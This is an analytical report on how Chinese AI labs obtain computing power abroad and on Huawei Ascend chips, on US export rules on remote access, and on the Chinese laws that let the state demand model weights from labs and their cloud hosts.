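The biggest Chinese companies have gone abroad for chips they can't import. Tencent reportedly agreed to lease about 100,000 chips from Oracle, an American cloud company, for $7 billion. That is $70,000 per chip, which would pay for four years at $2 per hour, or less time at the higher price of newer chips. ByteDance reportedly planned to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia. Both deals involve more chips than Moonshot's reported cluster at Alibaba.

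Such arrangements exploited a gap in the American rules. Since 2023 BIS has required a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's site in any country. But the requirement did not cover a Chinese company that remotely used chips owned by a Malaysian or American company, because only data crossed a border. Critics of BIS called this a loophole, though the users considered it ordinary cloud computing.

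Moonshot also reportedly looked for computing capacity in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters.

The White House made a more serious claim on July 22. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reports that he called this a breach of American export rules. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and Moonshot has still not publicly answered the claim about Thailand.

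Kratsios didn't publish his evidence. He could have learned about the servers from export records or intelligence, but he was also making a political case against a model that had embarrassed American companies. He said "likely," so Moonshot may not have trained K3 in Thailand at all. The claim about acquiring servers is legally stronger than the claim about using them. Selling GB300s to a Chinese company requires a license wherever the company is, as a Commerce Department memo repeated in May. In July it was much less clear that a Chinese company broke any rule by renting time on somebody else's GB300s.

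A Chinese cloud company has less power over a lab that uses a foreign data center. If the lab rents directly from a Thai company, Alibaba can't read the lab's disks or stop its work. If Alibaba rents the chips and sublets them to the lab, it can end the contract, but it needs the owner's permission to send its technicians into the building. Chinese police can't seize the machines either, so Beijing would have to work through the lab's managers, who live in China.

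In exchange, the lab becomes vulnerable to the United States. The owner of the data center needs American chips, spare parts and software, so it has a strong reason to drop a customer when BIS objects. An American owner such as Oracle has even less choice. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can also order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad. It is uncertain whether a court would use this law to obtain a Chinese lab's weights, but a lab with an unreleased model far ahead of its rivals would be reckless to rule this out.

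The lab can limit the damage by keeping copies of its checkpoints in China, so that it can resume training there if the foreign host cuts it off.

### The November rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a rule to close the gap. In the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

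The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access by controlling the chips. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a license if they know the data center will give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

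In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of chips directly, as it controls shipments. The November rule instead makes data center owners choose between their Chinese customers and their next delivery from Nvidia, and most would choose Nvidia.

The word "significant" has an exact meaning here. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million. For H200s that is:

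12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

For B200s, the limit is about 330 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 2,000 chips with the same score as the H200, so a run of that size would be well over the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be about 100 times the limit.

The limit applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones that share work. A lab could probably still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. It could serve many users that way, but it couldn't train a frontier model. The rule therefore restricts training much more than inference.

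The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance and Tencent run enormous recommender systems, so unlike Moonshot and MiniMax, they have a reason to keep big clusters abroad. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a cluster that ranks videos by day trains a language model at night. If some conglomerates keep computing power abroad in this way, the independent labs may again have to ask them for access.

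The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the sender reports them to BIS. Data center owners have to investigate who ultimately owns their customers, which would make it harder for a lab to hide by renting through a shell company in Singapore.

The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. That earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The United States now restricts the chips but not the weights.

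The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper products to China would total less than $10 billion a year at the pace of its best quarter. The Jefferies estimate may include sales to other customers in the five countries, but the gap suggests that Chinese companies were getting far more computing power from abroad than through licensed imports.

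It is too early to know how well the rule will achieve its goal of slowing Chinese AI. BIS may grant licenses, and it is taking comments until January. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deals are open to challenge. But if BIS enforces the rule strictly, Chinese labs will have to move much of their training back to China. Moonshot estimates that the time between its major releases could double without overseas computing, which suggests that it gets a large part of its useful capacity abroad. Under strict enforcement, it would need more capacity from Alibaba or another domestic host just as every other lab did too, which would give those hosts more power over the labs.

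### The threat to blacklist Moonshot

Washington could also act against Moonshot by name. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the US government was investigating the company over its chips and its use of Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened a blacklist the same month. *Kimi K3太强惹麻烦！美国指控月之暗面违规用GB300芯片训练* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that Congress was considering a bill to blacklist Chinese companies that improperly train on American models' outputs. No listing had followed by early December.

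The effect would depend on the list. If Moonshot were added to the Entity List, it would be in Zhipu's position, unable to use licensed H200s even at a Chinese host but still able to use the older chips Alibaba already owns. The Treasury's sanctions list would be much harsher, because Americans may not do business with anyone on it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to drop their talks about sharing revenue from K3, and foreign investors and banks would probably stay away from Moonshot's Hong Kong listing.

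Neither list would legally bind Alibaba inside China as it binds an American company. But Alibaba wants American licenses, and BIS could refuse them if Alibaba kept hosting a blacklisted lab. Alibaba would then have to weigh the rent Moonshot pays and its stake of about 20% in Moonshot against its future supply of chips. The United States can thus put pressure on a Chinese lab through its host, but only by making the host withhold computing power. It can't make Alibaba direct Moonshot's research, and Beijing might order Alibaba to keep the machines running.

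## What has been trained and served on Huawei Ascend chips

Labs don't need an American license to use Huawei's Ascend chips in China. If they could train their best models on these chips, they would depend much less on Alibaba and the few other hosts with large Nvidia clusters, and more on Huawei.

By late 2026, DeepSeek was serving many of its users on Ascend chips, and Zhipu was running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips of unspecified makes. Training has shifted to Chinese chips much less than serving has. Huawei has pre-trained large language models on its own chips, but there is no good public evidence that any leading independent lab has pre-trained one on Huawei chips. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then adjusts the model's weights for tasks such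 as coding.

### One Ascend chip against one Nvidia chip

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is for the first step of inference, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once. The 950DT is for training and for the second step of inference, when the model generates its answer one token at a time. In the table, a PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second.

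| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 8-bit numbers (PFLOPS) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The Ascend 950DT does half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but it reads its memory slightly faster. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Ascend chips are therefore most competitive on work limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic.

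DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each token, according to Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. At one byte per parameter, the hardware has to read 13 GB of weights to produce one token, which takes about 3 milliseconds on an Ascend 950DT and about 8 on a 950PR. Real systems spread the weights over several chips and answer many users in one pass, but memory bandwidth still determines much of the speed at which they generate answers.

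### Linking weaker chips into a supernode

Huawei makes up for its weaker chips partly by connecting more of them. In an ordinary cluster, fast links join the eight chips in a server, and traffic to other servers uses a much slower network. A supernode extends the fast links to hundreds of chips across many racks. Programs can address all the chips' memory as a single pool, according to 黄's (2026) account of Huawei's September conference, *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*.

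This design suits mixture-of-experts models, the type that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all make. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few. Huawei's own Pangu Ultra MoE works roughly like this:

1. The experts are spread over many chips, so that each chip stores only a few.
2. When a token reaches a layer of the model, a small router picks 8 of that layer's 256 experts.
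3. The token's data travels to the chips that hold those experts.
4. Those chips do their calculations and send back the results, which go on to the next of the model's 61 layers.

The chips exchange data at almost every layer, so slow links would leave them idle much of the time. Fast links across a larger group of chips let Huawei put fewer experts on each one, so each chip has less to store and calculate.

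CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 2025 supernode, links 384 chips at 0.4 TB per second each. Nvidia's usual system links 72 chips at 0.9 TB per second each. Beyond those 72 chips, Nvidia's speed drops to about 0.1 TB per second, roughly a quarter of Huawei's.

Huawei says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of ordinary servers, and that supernodes of about 4,000 chips would raise utilization of computing power 2.75-fold. The projected increase comes from a simulation by Huawei's own laboratory, not from a customer's measurements.

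Advertised system sizes are a poor guide to what labs use. Epoch AI lists an Ascend 950 system of 8,192 chips, arranged in eight pods of 1,024, in which distant chips share congested links. The state news agency Xinhua gives the maximum as 1,024 chips for that generation and 4,096 for the next, the Ascend 960 (董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*). DeepSeek's joint project with Huawei uses 128 chips.

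### What it takes to leave CUDA

Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a programming toolkit that works with many kinds of chips. Underneath it are thousands of small programs called kernels, which tell a particular chip how to multiply two tables of numbers or move data. Nvidia and its customers have been writing kernels in CUDA for almost twenty years, and few of them work on an Ascend chip. To move a model, a lab's engineers have to:

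1. Install Huawei's adapter, which replaces standard PyTorch operations with the equivalents in CANN.
2. Rewrite any kernel that has no equivalent. The labs with the most original designs have the most of these.
3. Tune the new kernels. An Ascend chip has separate units for multiplying tables and for simpler arithmetic, and one sits idle if the other is late.
4. Switch to Huawei's library for communication between chips.
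5. Check that the model still gives the same answers.

Even vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes constant work to support on Ascend. It needs a separate plugin that replaces large parts of the original program. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), the plugin has only some of the Nvidia version's features, which vary by release.

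AMD's chips show how much this work matters. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, AMD's MI355X could run it at only one or two tokens per second for each user, which was too slow to use. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that AMD's engineers made the model run more than 100 times faster on the same hardware within a month, mostly by replacing makeshift kernels.

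Some of Huawei's Chinese rivals try to make their chips run CUDA programs. Huawei refused to do this because CUDA might one day become incompatible or unavailable, its rotating chairman said in TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*. But a lab that rewrites its software for Huawei's CANN takes a similar risk. Huawei reduced that risk somewhat in September 2025 by promising to make CANN open source by the end of the year. With the source code, a lab can fix faults without waiting for Huawei.

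### Why training is harder to move than inference

Training needs more of what Ascend chips lack than inference does. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's model team, reports that arithmetic usually limits the speed of training, while memory usually limits inference. During training, the chips must also store intermediate results from the forward calculation for use in the backward one, which works out the corrections to the model's weights.

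Training also requires all the chips to work in step, so if one of 10,000 fails, the rest may have to stop and go back to the last checkpoint. Inference can run as hundreds of separate copies, so a failed server loses only the requests it was handling.

Software faults are harder to notice in training than in inference. An engineer who moves a finished model to a new chip can compare its answers with those from the old chip. During training there are no correct weights to compare with, so a slightly wrong kernel can spoil weeks of work before anyone sees that the model is learning badly. Even Nvidia's software can have faults, and one of its inference programs gave V4 Pro's users corrupted output for over a week because it used the wrong size for part of the model.

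Training work also changes more than serving work. A lab may serve the same model for months, which gives engineers time to tune a fixed set of kernels. Meanwhile, its researchers keep trying new designs, each of which may need new kernels that a lab in a hurry would rather not wait for.

Moving inference for a published model to Ascend does not change who holds a lab's unreleased weights, because the weights it is still training stay wherever the Nvidia chips are.

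### The record so far

The table lists the main cases, including one on domestic chips that may not all be Ascend.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Chips | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 8,192 | Pre-training and post-training |
| May 2025 | Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | About 6,000 | Pre-training and post-training |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek R1, served by Huawei | 671 billion | Part of a 384-chip supernode | Inference |
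| 2025 | DeepSeek R2 | Not public | Not public | Training, reportedly failed |
| January 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-Image | 16 billion | Not public | Training, partly from an existing model |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion (Pro) | Not public | Inference |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4, adapted by outsiders | Up to 1.6 trillion | A supernode | Post-training |
| August 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | Over 100,000 domestic chips | Inference |
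| December 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not public | Not public | Inference |

#### Huawei's own models

The strongest evidence that Ascend chips can handle pre-training comes from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model that Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens at more than 50% utilization, which is the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed put to use. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia H100s. But high utilization is easier to reach on slower chips, and Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning that every token uses all the weights.

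Mixture-of-experts models are harder. Huawei's first attempt at Pangu Ultra MoE reached a utilization of 18.9%. By reorganizing how the chips exchanged data and balancing the load between experts, its engineers raised this to 30.0% and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, a trillion tokens take:

1,000,000,000,000 / 1,460,000 ≈ 685,000 seconds, or about 8 days

On 6,000 chips, that is 1.14 million chip-hours. DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens for its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, so each H800 did about as much work as six of Huawei's chips. The two models are similar in size, but the comparison is rough because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which is faster, and Huawei used the old 910B. Still, it suggests why a lab with access to Nvidia chips would have stayed with them in 2025.

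Huawei also designed the model to suit the chip, simulating about 10,000 designs and choosing one of the fastest on Ascend. An independent lab could do the same, but its model might then run less well on other chips, which would give the lab another reason to keep buying from Huawei.

Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend and CANN. It also called them the only Chinese technology that supports pre-training. The count includes models of every size, and the claim to be the only one seems to conflict with Alibaba's statement that it trains Qwen on its own chips.

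#### DeepSeek's failed run

The best-known attempt by an independent lab to train a model on Ascend chips was DeepSeek's. After its R1 model became famous in early 2025, DeepSeek tried to train the successor, R2, on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Financial Times first reported this in August 2025, citing anonymous sources, and Epoch AI repeats it as fact.

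The Financial Times also reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. If so, this is a small example of the state influencing a lab's technical choices. Officials could persuade DeepSeek to try the chips, but their influence did little to solve the engineering problem, and they didn't make the lab keep using chips that didn't work.

#### GLM-Image and outside post-training

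Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend servers. The project shows that Zhipu's engineers can run a full training process on Huawei's hardware at a modest size. Many reports treated it as proof that a Chinese lab could now do without Nvidia, but GLM-Image has only 16 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 170 times as many. The larger of GLM-Image's two parts also started from the weights of a language model that Zhipu had released earlier, so Zhipu didn't have to teach it language from scratch on Ascend.

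Post-training on Ascend is further along. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that updated all the weights of the DeepSeek V4 models on an Ascend supernode. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) extended the work to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures at a task. A lab short of Nvidia chips could keep the ones it has for pre-training and do some of its post-training on Ascend. Reinforcement learning is a good candidate because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which is inference.

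#### Serving DeepSeek's models

Inference on Ascend chips has progressed quickly. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, June 2025) reported that each chip in Huawei's supernode could generate 1,943 tokens per second, shared among many users, when running DeepSeek R1. Huawei ran the test itself, using a model that DeepSeek had published.

DeepSeek itself began to take part with V4. Shan and colleagues report that some of its official service has run on Huawei chips since release day. V4 worked with both CUDA and CANN on release day, whereas V3 and R1 had worked only with CUDA. DeepSeek also designed parts of V4 with Ascend in mind. For a million-token conversation, the new design cuts working memory about 50-fold, which particularly helps chips that are short of fast memory.

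On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published programming tools for Ascend, including libraries for calculation and communication. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Huawei supported the work. DeepSeek emphasized TileLang, an open-source kernel-writing language that it considers simpler than CUDA. Code in such a language needs less rewriting for a new chip, so these tools could make it easier for labs to switch away from Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

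DeepSeek followed in December with DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of real use on Ascend 950 chips. The median wait for the first token was 0.277 seconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that text, which helps explain the short wait.

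Each chip earned 118 yuan ($17.60) per hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would pay for itself in about 47 days if it were always busy and electricity, servers and networks cost nothing. Real returns must be lower, but the revenue is high enough to cover substantial costs. DeepSeek now has a commercial reason to use Ascend for inference even if nobody asks it to.

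A commentator in the same article called this an example of training Chinese models on Chinese chips. But DeepSeek's figures cover only inference, and DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek has released better tools since the R2 failure, but no successful pre-training run has been reported since.

### Zhipu's 100,000 domestic chips

Zhipu needs far more inference than it did a year ago because it now sells mainly cloud services. In the first half of 2025, it earned most of its money by installing models on customers' machines. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that cloud services brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Zhipu now pays for the computing that its customers use to run its models, and a host that cut it off could stop most of its sales.

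After Zhipu released GLM-5 in February, demand nearly used up the company's computing power within a week, and it had to temporarily stop selling its main coding subscription, according to *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026), a column on Huxiu.

Zhipu says it now runs inference on a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips, and that its cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of the year. Part of the fall came from better use of the chips, as Zhipu tripled the performance it first got from the same hardware. The models changed too, and GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, has a new design meant to be cheap to run. The 80% fall therefore doesn't measure Chinese chips against Nvidia's. Zhipu says only that domestic chips have reached similar value for money in coding work.

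Memory was the main technical problem. A model keeps a working record of the conversation, which grows with its length, and Zhipu wanted to support conversations of a million tokens on chips with too little memory and bandwidth. Its engineers used several workarounds:

- They used extra arithmetic to save bandwidth. A chip can, for example, recalculate a value instead of fetching it from memory.
- They used extra communication to save memory, which generally means spreading data over more chips.
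- They divided the work among separate groups of chips, one to process images and other inputs, one to read prompts and one to write answers.

An AI agent running on GLM-5.3 helped write the kernels, and Zhipu says this halved the development time. If AI keeps getting better at such work, every lab will find it easier to leave Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN.

The "domestic" cluster doesn't necessarily use Ascend chips, as Zhipu's description of it gives no chipmaker, owner or location. When Zhipu released GLM-5, it named Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin as suppliers of inference chips, so the cluster may use chips from several companies. Zhipu connected the chips with a fast network of its own design, so it may not simply be renting Huawei's standard supernodes.

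Zhipu probably doesn't own most of the chips. At an assumed $20,000 each, 100,000 would cost $2 billion, about 14 times its revenue in the half year. Older chips would be cheaper, but the total would still be very large for a company that lost about $300 million in the same period. Inference can run at many sites, so the "cluster" may be spread over several data centers. Some could be city computing centers, many of which have Chinese chips that the labs didn't want for training, but no public contract confirms that Zhipu uses them.

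Zhipu is on the US Entity List, but it doesn't rely on domestic chips alone. In September, it disclosed agreements with several large foreign clouds, which will run its models on their own hardware for a share of the revenue. It describes domestic chips as a main resource for inference, but not for training.

### Kimi K3 on Ascend and on Alibaba's chips

Huawei Ascend and Alibaba Cloud both supported Kimi K3 from the day Moonshot published its weights, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Alibaba's support reportedly included Zhenwu, the AI chip designed by its subsidiary T-Head. Some readers took this as a sign that Moonshot had trained K3 on Chinese chips.

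First-day support shows only that engineers prepared the software to run the finished model. They might have needed early access to the design or the weights, but not to the machines that Moonshot used for training. The public evidence about those training machines, including Bloomberg's report about Alibaba and the White House's accusations, concerns Nvidia chips.

The support does matter for anyone who might copy a model, because a host that secretly copied one as large as K3 wouldn't need scarce Nvidia chips to use it. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, an installation guide, explains how to run a compressed version of the model it is named after on a single server with eight Ascend chips. K3 is about ten times as large, but at one byte per parameter its weights would fit on 19 of the 950DTs. Running it would take somewhat more chips, to leave room for working memory.

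Alibaba said in March that T-Head had delivered 470,000 Zhenwu AI chips in total, and that they were widely used to train and serve Qwen. Alibaba also rents them to outside customers. By comparison, Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. On paper, these chips equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

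| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled Korean memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Mostly fast Chinese memory, some smuggled |

The main limit on Ascend output is the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, stacked memory that AI chips normally use. American rules cut off most foreign supplies in December 2024, and China's main producer, CXMT, is only starting to make HBM in quantity. Huawei's stockpile will probably run out this year. Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba want the same Chinese memory for their own chips.

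The processors are a second limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most advanced equipment and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Only the 950DT is well suited to training a new frontier model. It would take about 40,000 of them to match the 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly uses at Alibaba. This year's entire 950DT output would supply eight clusters of that size if none of the chips were used for inference, but DeepSeek is already using some for that.

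Huawei has brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, and it expects customers to use its systems widely for training next year. But it admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

The research firm Bernstein expects Huawei to take more than 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia only about 8%, the Huxiu column reports. These are shares of sales in China, where Washington and Beijing have both restricted Nvidia's sales. They leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, Nvidia chips that hosts bought years ago, and probably most smuggled chips. Huawei can therefore lead the Chinese market while the labs still do most of their training on Nvidia chips.

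### What a chip supplier can do to a lab

When a cloud host switches to Huawei's Ascend chips, the host still has custody of the lab's weights, because Huawei only supplies the chips. If Alibaba installs Ascend chips in its own data center, for example, Alibaba can still stop the machines or copy what is on them, and Huawei normally can't do either remotely.

Huawei's power over a lab would take effect more slowly. It could delay new chips, stop providing spare parts or stop helping the lab's engineers solve software problems. Existing machines would keep working until too many failed. This would hurt a lab over months and might not matter in a takeoff that lasted weeks, unless the lab needed many new chips at once.

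Because Ascend chips are scarce, it matters more who gets them first. Huawei is the only maker, so a lab it turns down can't buy them from another seller. In April, several news outlets reported that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had paid deposits for Huawei's new chips. An independent lab may therefore have to wait behind these conglomerates, and end up renting Ascend chips from them as it now rents Nvidia's.

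A supplier also has more chance to observe a lab's work when its chip is new and difficult to use. When Huawei sent engineers to help with R2, they presumably saw something of how DeepSeek built and trained its models. Epoch AI thinks such cooperation could give Huawei early knowledge of frontier designs, which would help it improve its chips. Labs that publish their designs may not mind, but a lab whose secret method had put it far ahead would have to choose between getting Huawei's help and keeping the method secret.

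A lab that uses Ascend chips is less exposed to US restrictions than one that uses Nvidia's. The United States can't stop Huawei from repairing its chips in China, although it can restrict the memory and equipment Huawei needs to make more. But a lab that switches from Nvidia to Huawei replaces a supplier that answers to the US government with one that the Chinese government can pressure. It can reduce both risks by keeping its software compatible with both companies' chips, as DeepSeek does with DeepInfer.

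When Huawei also runs the data center, it is both chip supplier and host. Huawei Cloud has sold access to models on its own supernodes since 2025, using a system described in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). It began renting out whole Ascend 950 clusters in China on September 30, 2026, and planned to offer them abroad from November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). A lab that trained on these clusters would depend on Huawei for its chips, software, repairs and data center, and Huawei would also have custody of the model's weights.

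Alibaba already owns a large stake in Moonshot and reportedly hosts it. It could gain even more leverage if a shortage of Nvidia chips pushed Moonshot onto Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips, because Moonshot would then have to retune its software before it could train efficiently anywhere else.

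## What Chinese law lets the state demand, and how it has intervened

When a lab trains on Huawei chips in a Chinese data center, the lab, its host and its chip supplier all have to obey Chinese law. Security agencies can legally demand data, including model weights, from either the lab or the host. In a national emergency, the state can also take over a data center. No peacetime statute clearly lets officials tell a private lab what to research, but they can informally pressure the people who run it.

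Officials have mostly dealt directly with companies and their founders. There is no widely reported case of officials using a cloud host to take, block or redirect a lab's unreleased model.

### The main laws

| Law | Whom it binds | What officials could demand | Does it reach model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Every organization and citizen, so both host and lab | Help with intelligence work, access to files, temporary use of premises and equipment | Probably, if an agency treats its request as intelligence work |
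| Data Security Law (2021) | Both | Data for national security or a criminal investigation | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Both | Technical help for security agencies, an end to illegal content | Probably, through the technical help |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (revised 2026) | Both | Facilities, equipment and people, once the state mobilizes | Yes, along with the machines that hold them |
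| Technology export rules | Whoever transfers the technology abroad, usually the lab | A license application before the transfer | Possibly, but only to stop them leaving China |
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Anyone who offers AI services to the Chinese public, including a host that sells access to models | Information on training data and algorithms, corrections to a model's answers | They don't require a copy, but can require retraining |

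### Getting data from a lab or its host

The Data Security Law gives the state its clearest legal route to a lab's weights. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which covers weights stored on a disk. Article 35 lets police and national security agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The agencies must first complete "strict approval formalities", and the organizations concerned must cooperate.

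The article doesn't require an agency to ask the data's owner, so the agency could ask Alibaba, rather than MiniMax, for a MiniMax checkpoint. If only MiniMax held the encryption keys, the agency would probably need MiniMax's help as well.

Chinese police normally get approval for searches from their own superiors, so "strict approval" need not mean a court warrant. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law*, from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, still suggested that an early draft of the article might be a step toward limiting the broad intelligence law, because it tried to define a lawful process for requesting data.

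The fine for refusing is at most 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), which would be negligible for a company worth billions. A lab or host that refused would worry much more about its licenses, its planned stock market listing and its managers' freedom.

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires "network operators" to provide technical support to police and national security agencies, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The term covers owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services through them, so it includes Alibaba Cloud and almost certainly Moonshot. An agency that couldn't find the weights among thousands of disks could use this article to get help from Alibaba's engineers. The translation lists no specific penalty for refusing.

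The same law protects labs from their hosts. Article 29 forbids stealing data from a network, with fines of up to 1 million yuan for companies. Alibaba's engineers would be breaking the law if they copied Moonshot's unreleased weights for the Qwen team, but complying with it if they made the copy at a security agency's lawful request.

Officials can also stop a service. Under Article 52, they can order a network operator to stop transmitting illegal information. In the worst cases of disobedience, they can fine the operator up to 10 million yuan, close its app or revoke its operating license. Article 52 works well against a public chatbot but less well against a training run, which publishes nothing. Article 58 is more flexible. It lets provincial or higher authorities summon the head of a company whose network they think poses fairly large security risks, and the company then has to make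 the changes they require. Officials could probably use Article 58 to halt a training run they considered dangerous.

These laws apply to networks in mainland China. If a lab trains its models abroad, an agency can still demand that the lab's managers in Beijing download the weights and hand them over.

### The dispute over the intelligence law

Foreign critics of Chinese technology companies usually cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. In the translation used by Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, it obliges every organization and citizen to help with state intelligence work "according to law". Other articles in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) give details. An agency could use them against a cloud host roughly as follows:

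1. Its officers ask the host for any support they need (Article 14).
2. With the right papers, they enter restricted areas, question staff and examine or take files (Article 16).
3. They use or requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings. They have to return these afterward and pay for the use and any damage (Article 17).
4. The host keeps the operation secret (Article 7).
5. Anyone who obstructs the officers can face up to 15 days in detention, or criminal charges in serious cases (Article 28).

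The fourth step matters most to a lab because, if Alibaba gave an agency a copy of Moonshot's weights, Alibaba could be breaking the law by telling Moonshot, whatever their contract says about confidentiality.

Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, reads the law as imposing an open-ended duty. The law doesn't define "intelligence" or "obstruct", and it gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. People can complain if officers exceed their powers, but perhaps only to the agencies themselves, and the law provides no procedure for delaying or suing over an improper demand. American companies, by contrast, have often challenged intelligence requests in federal court.

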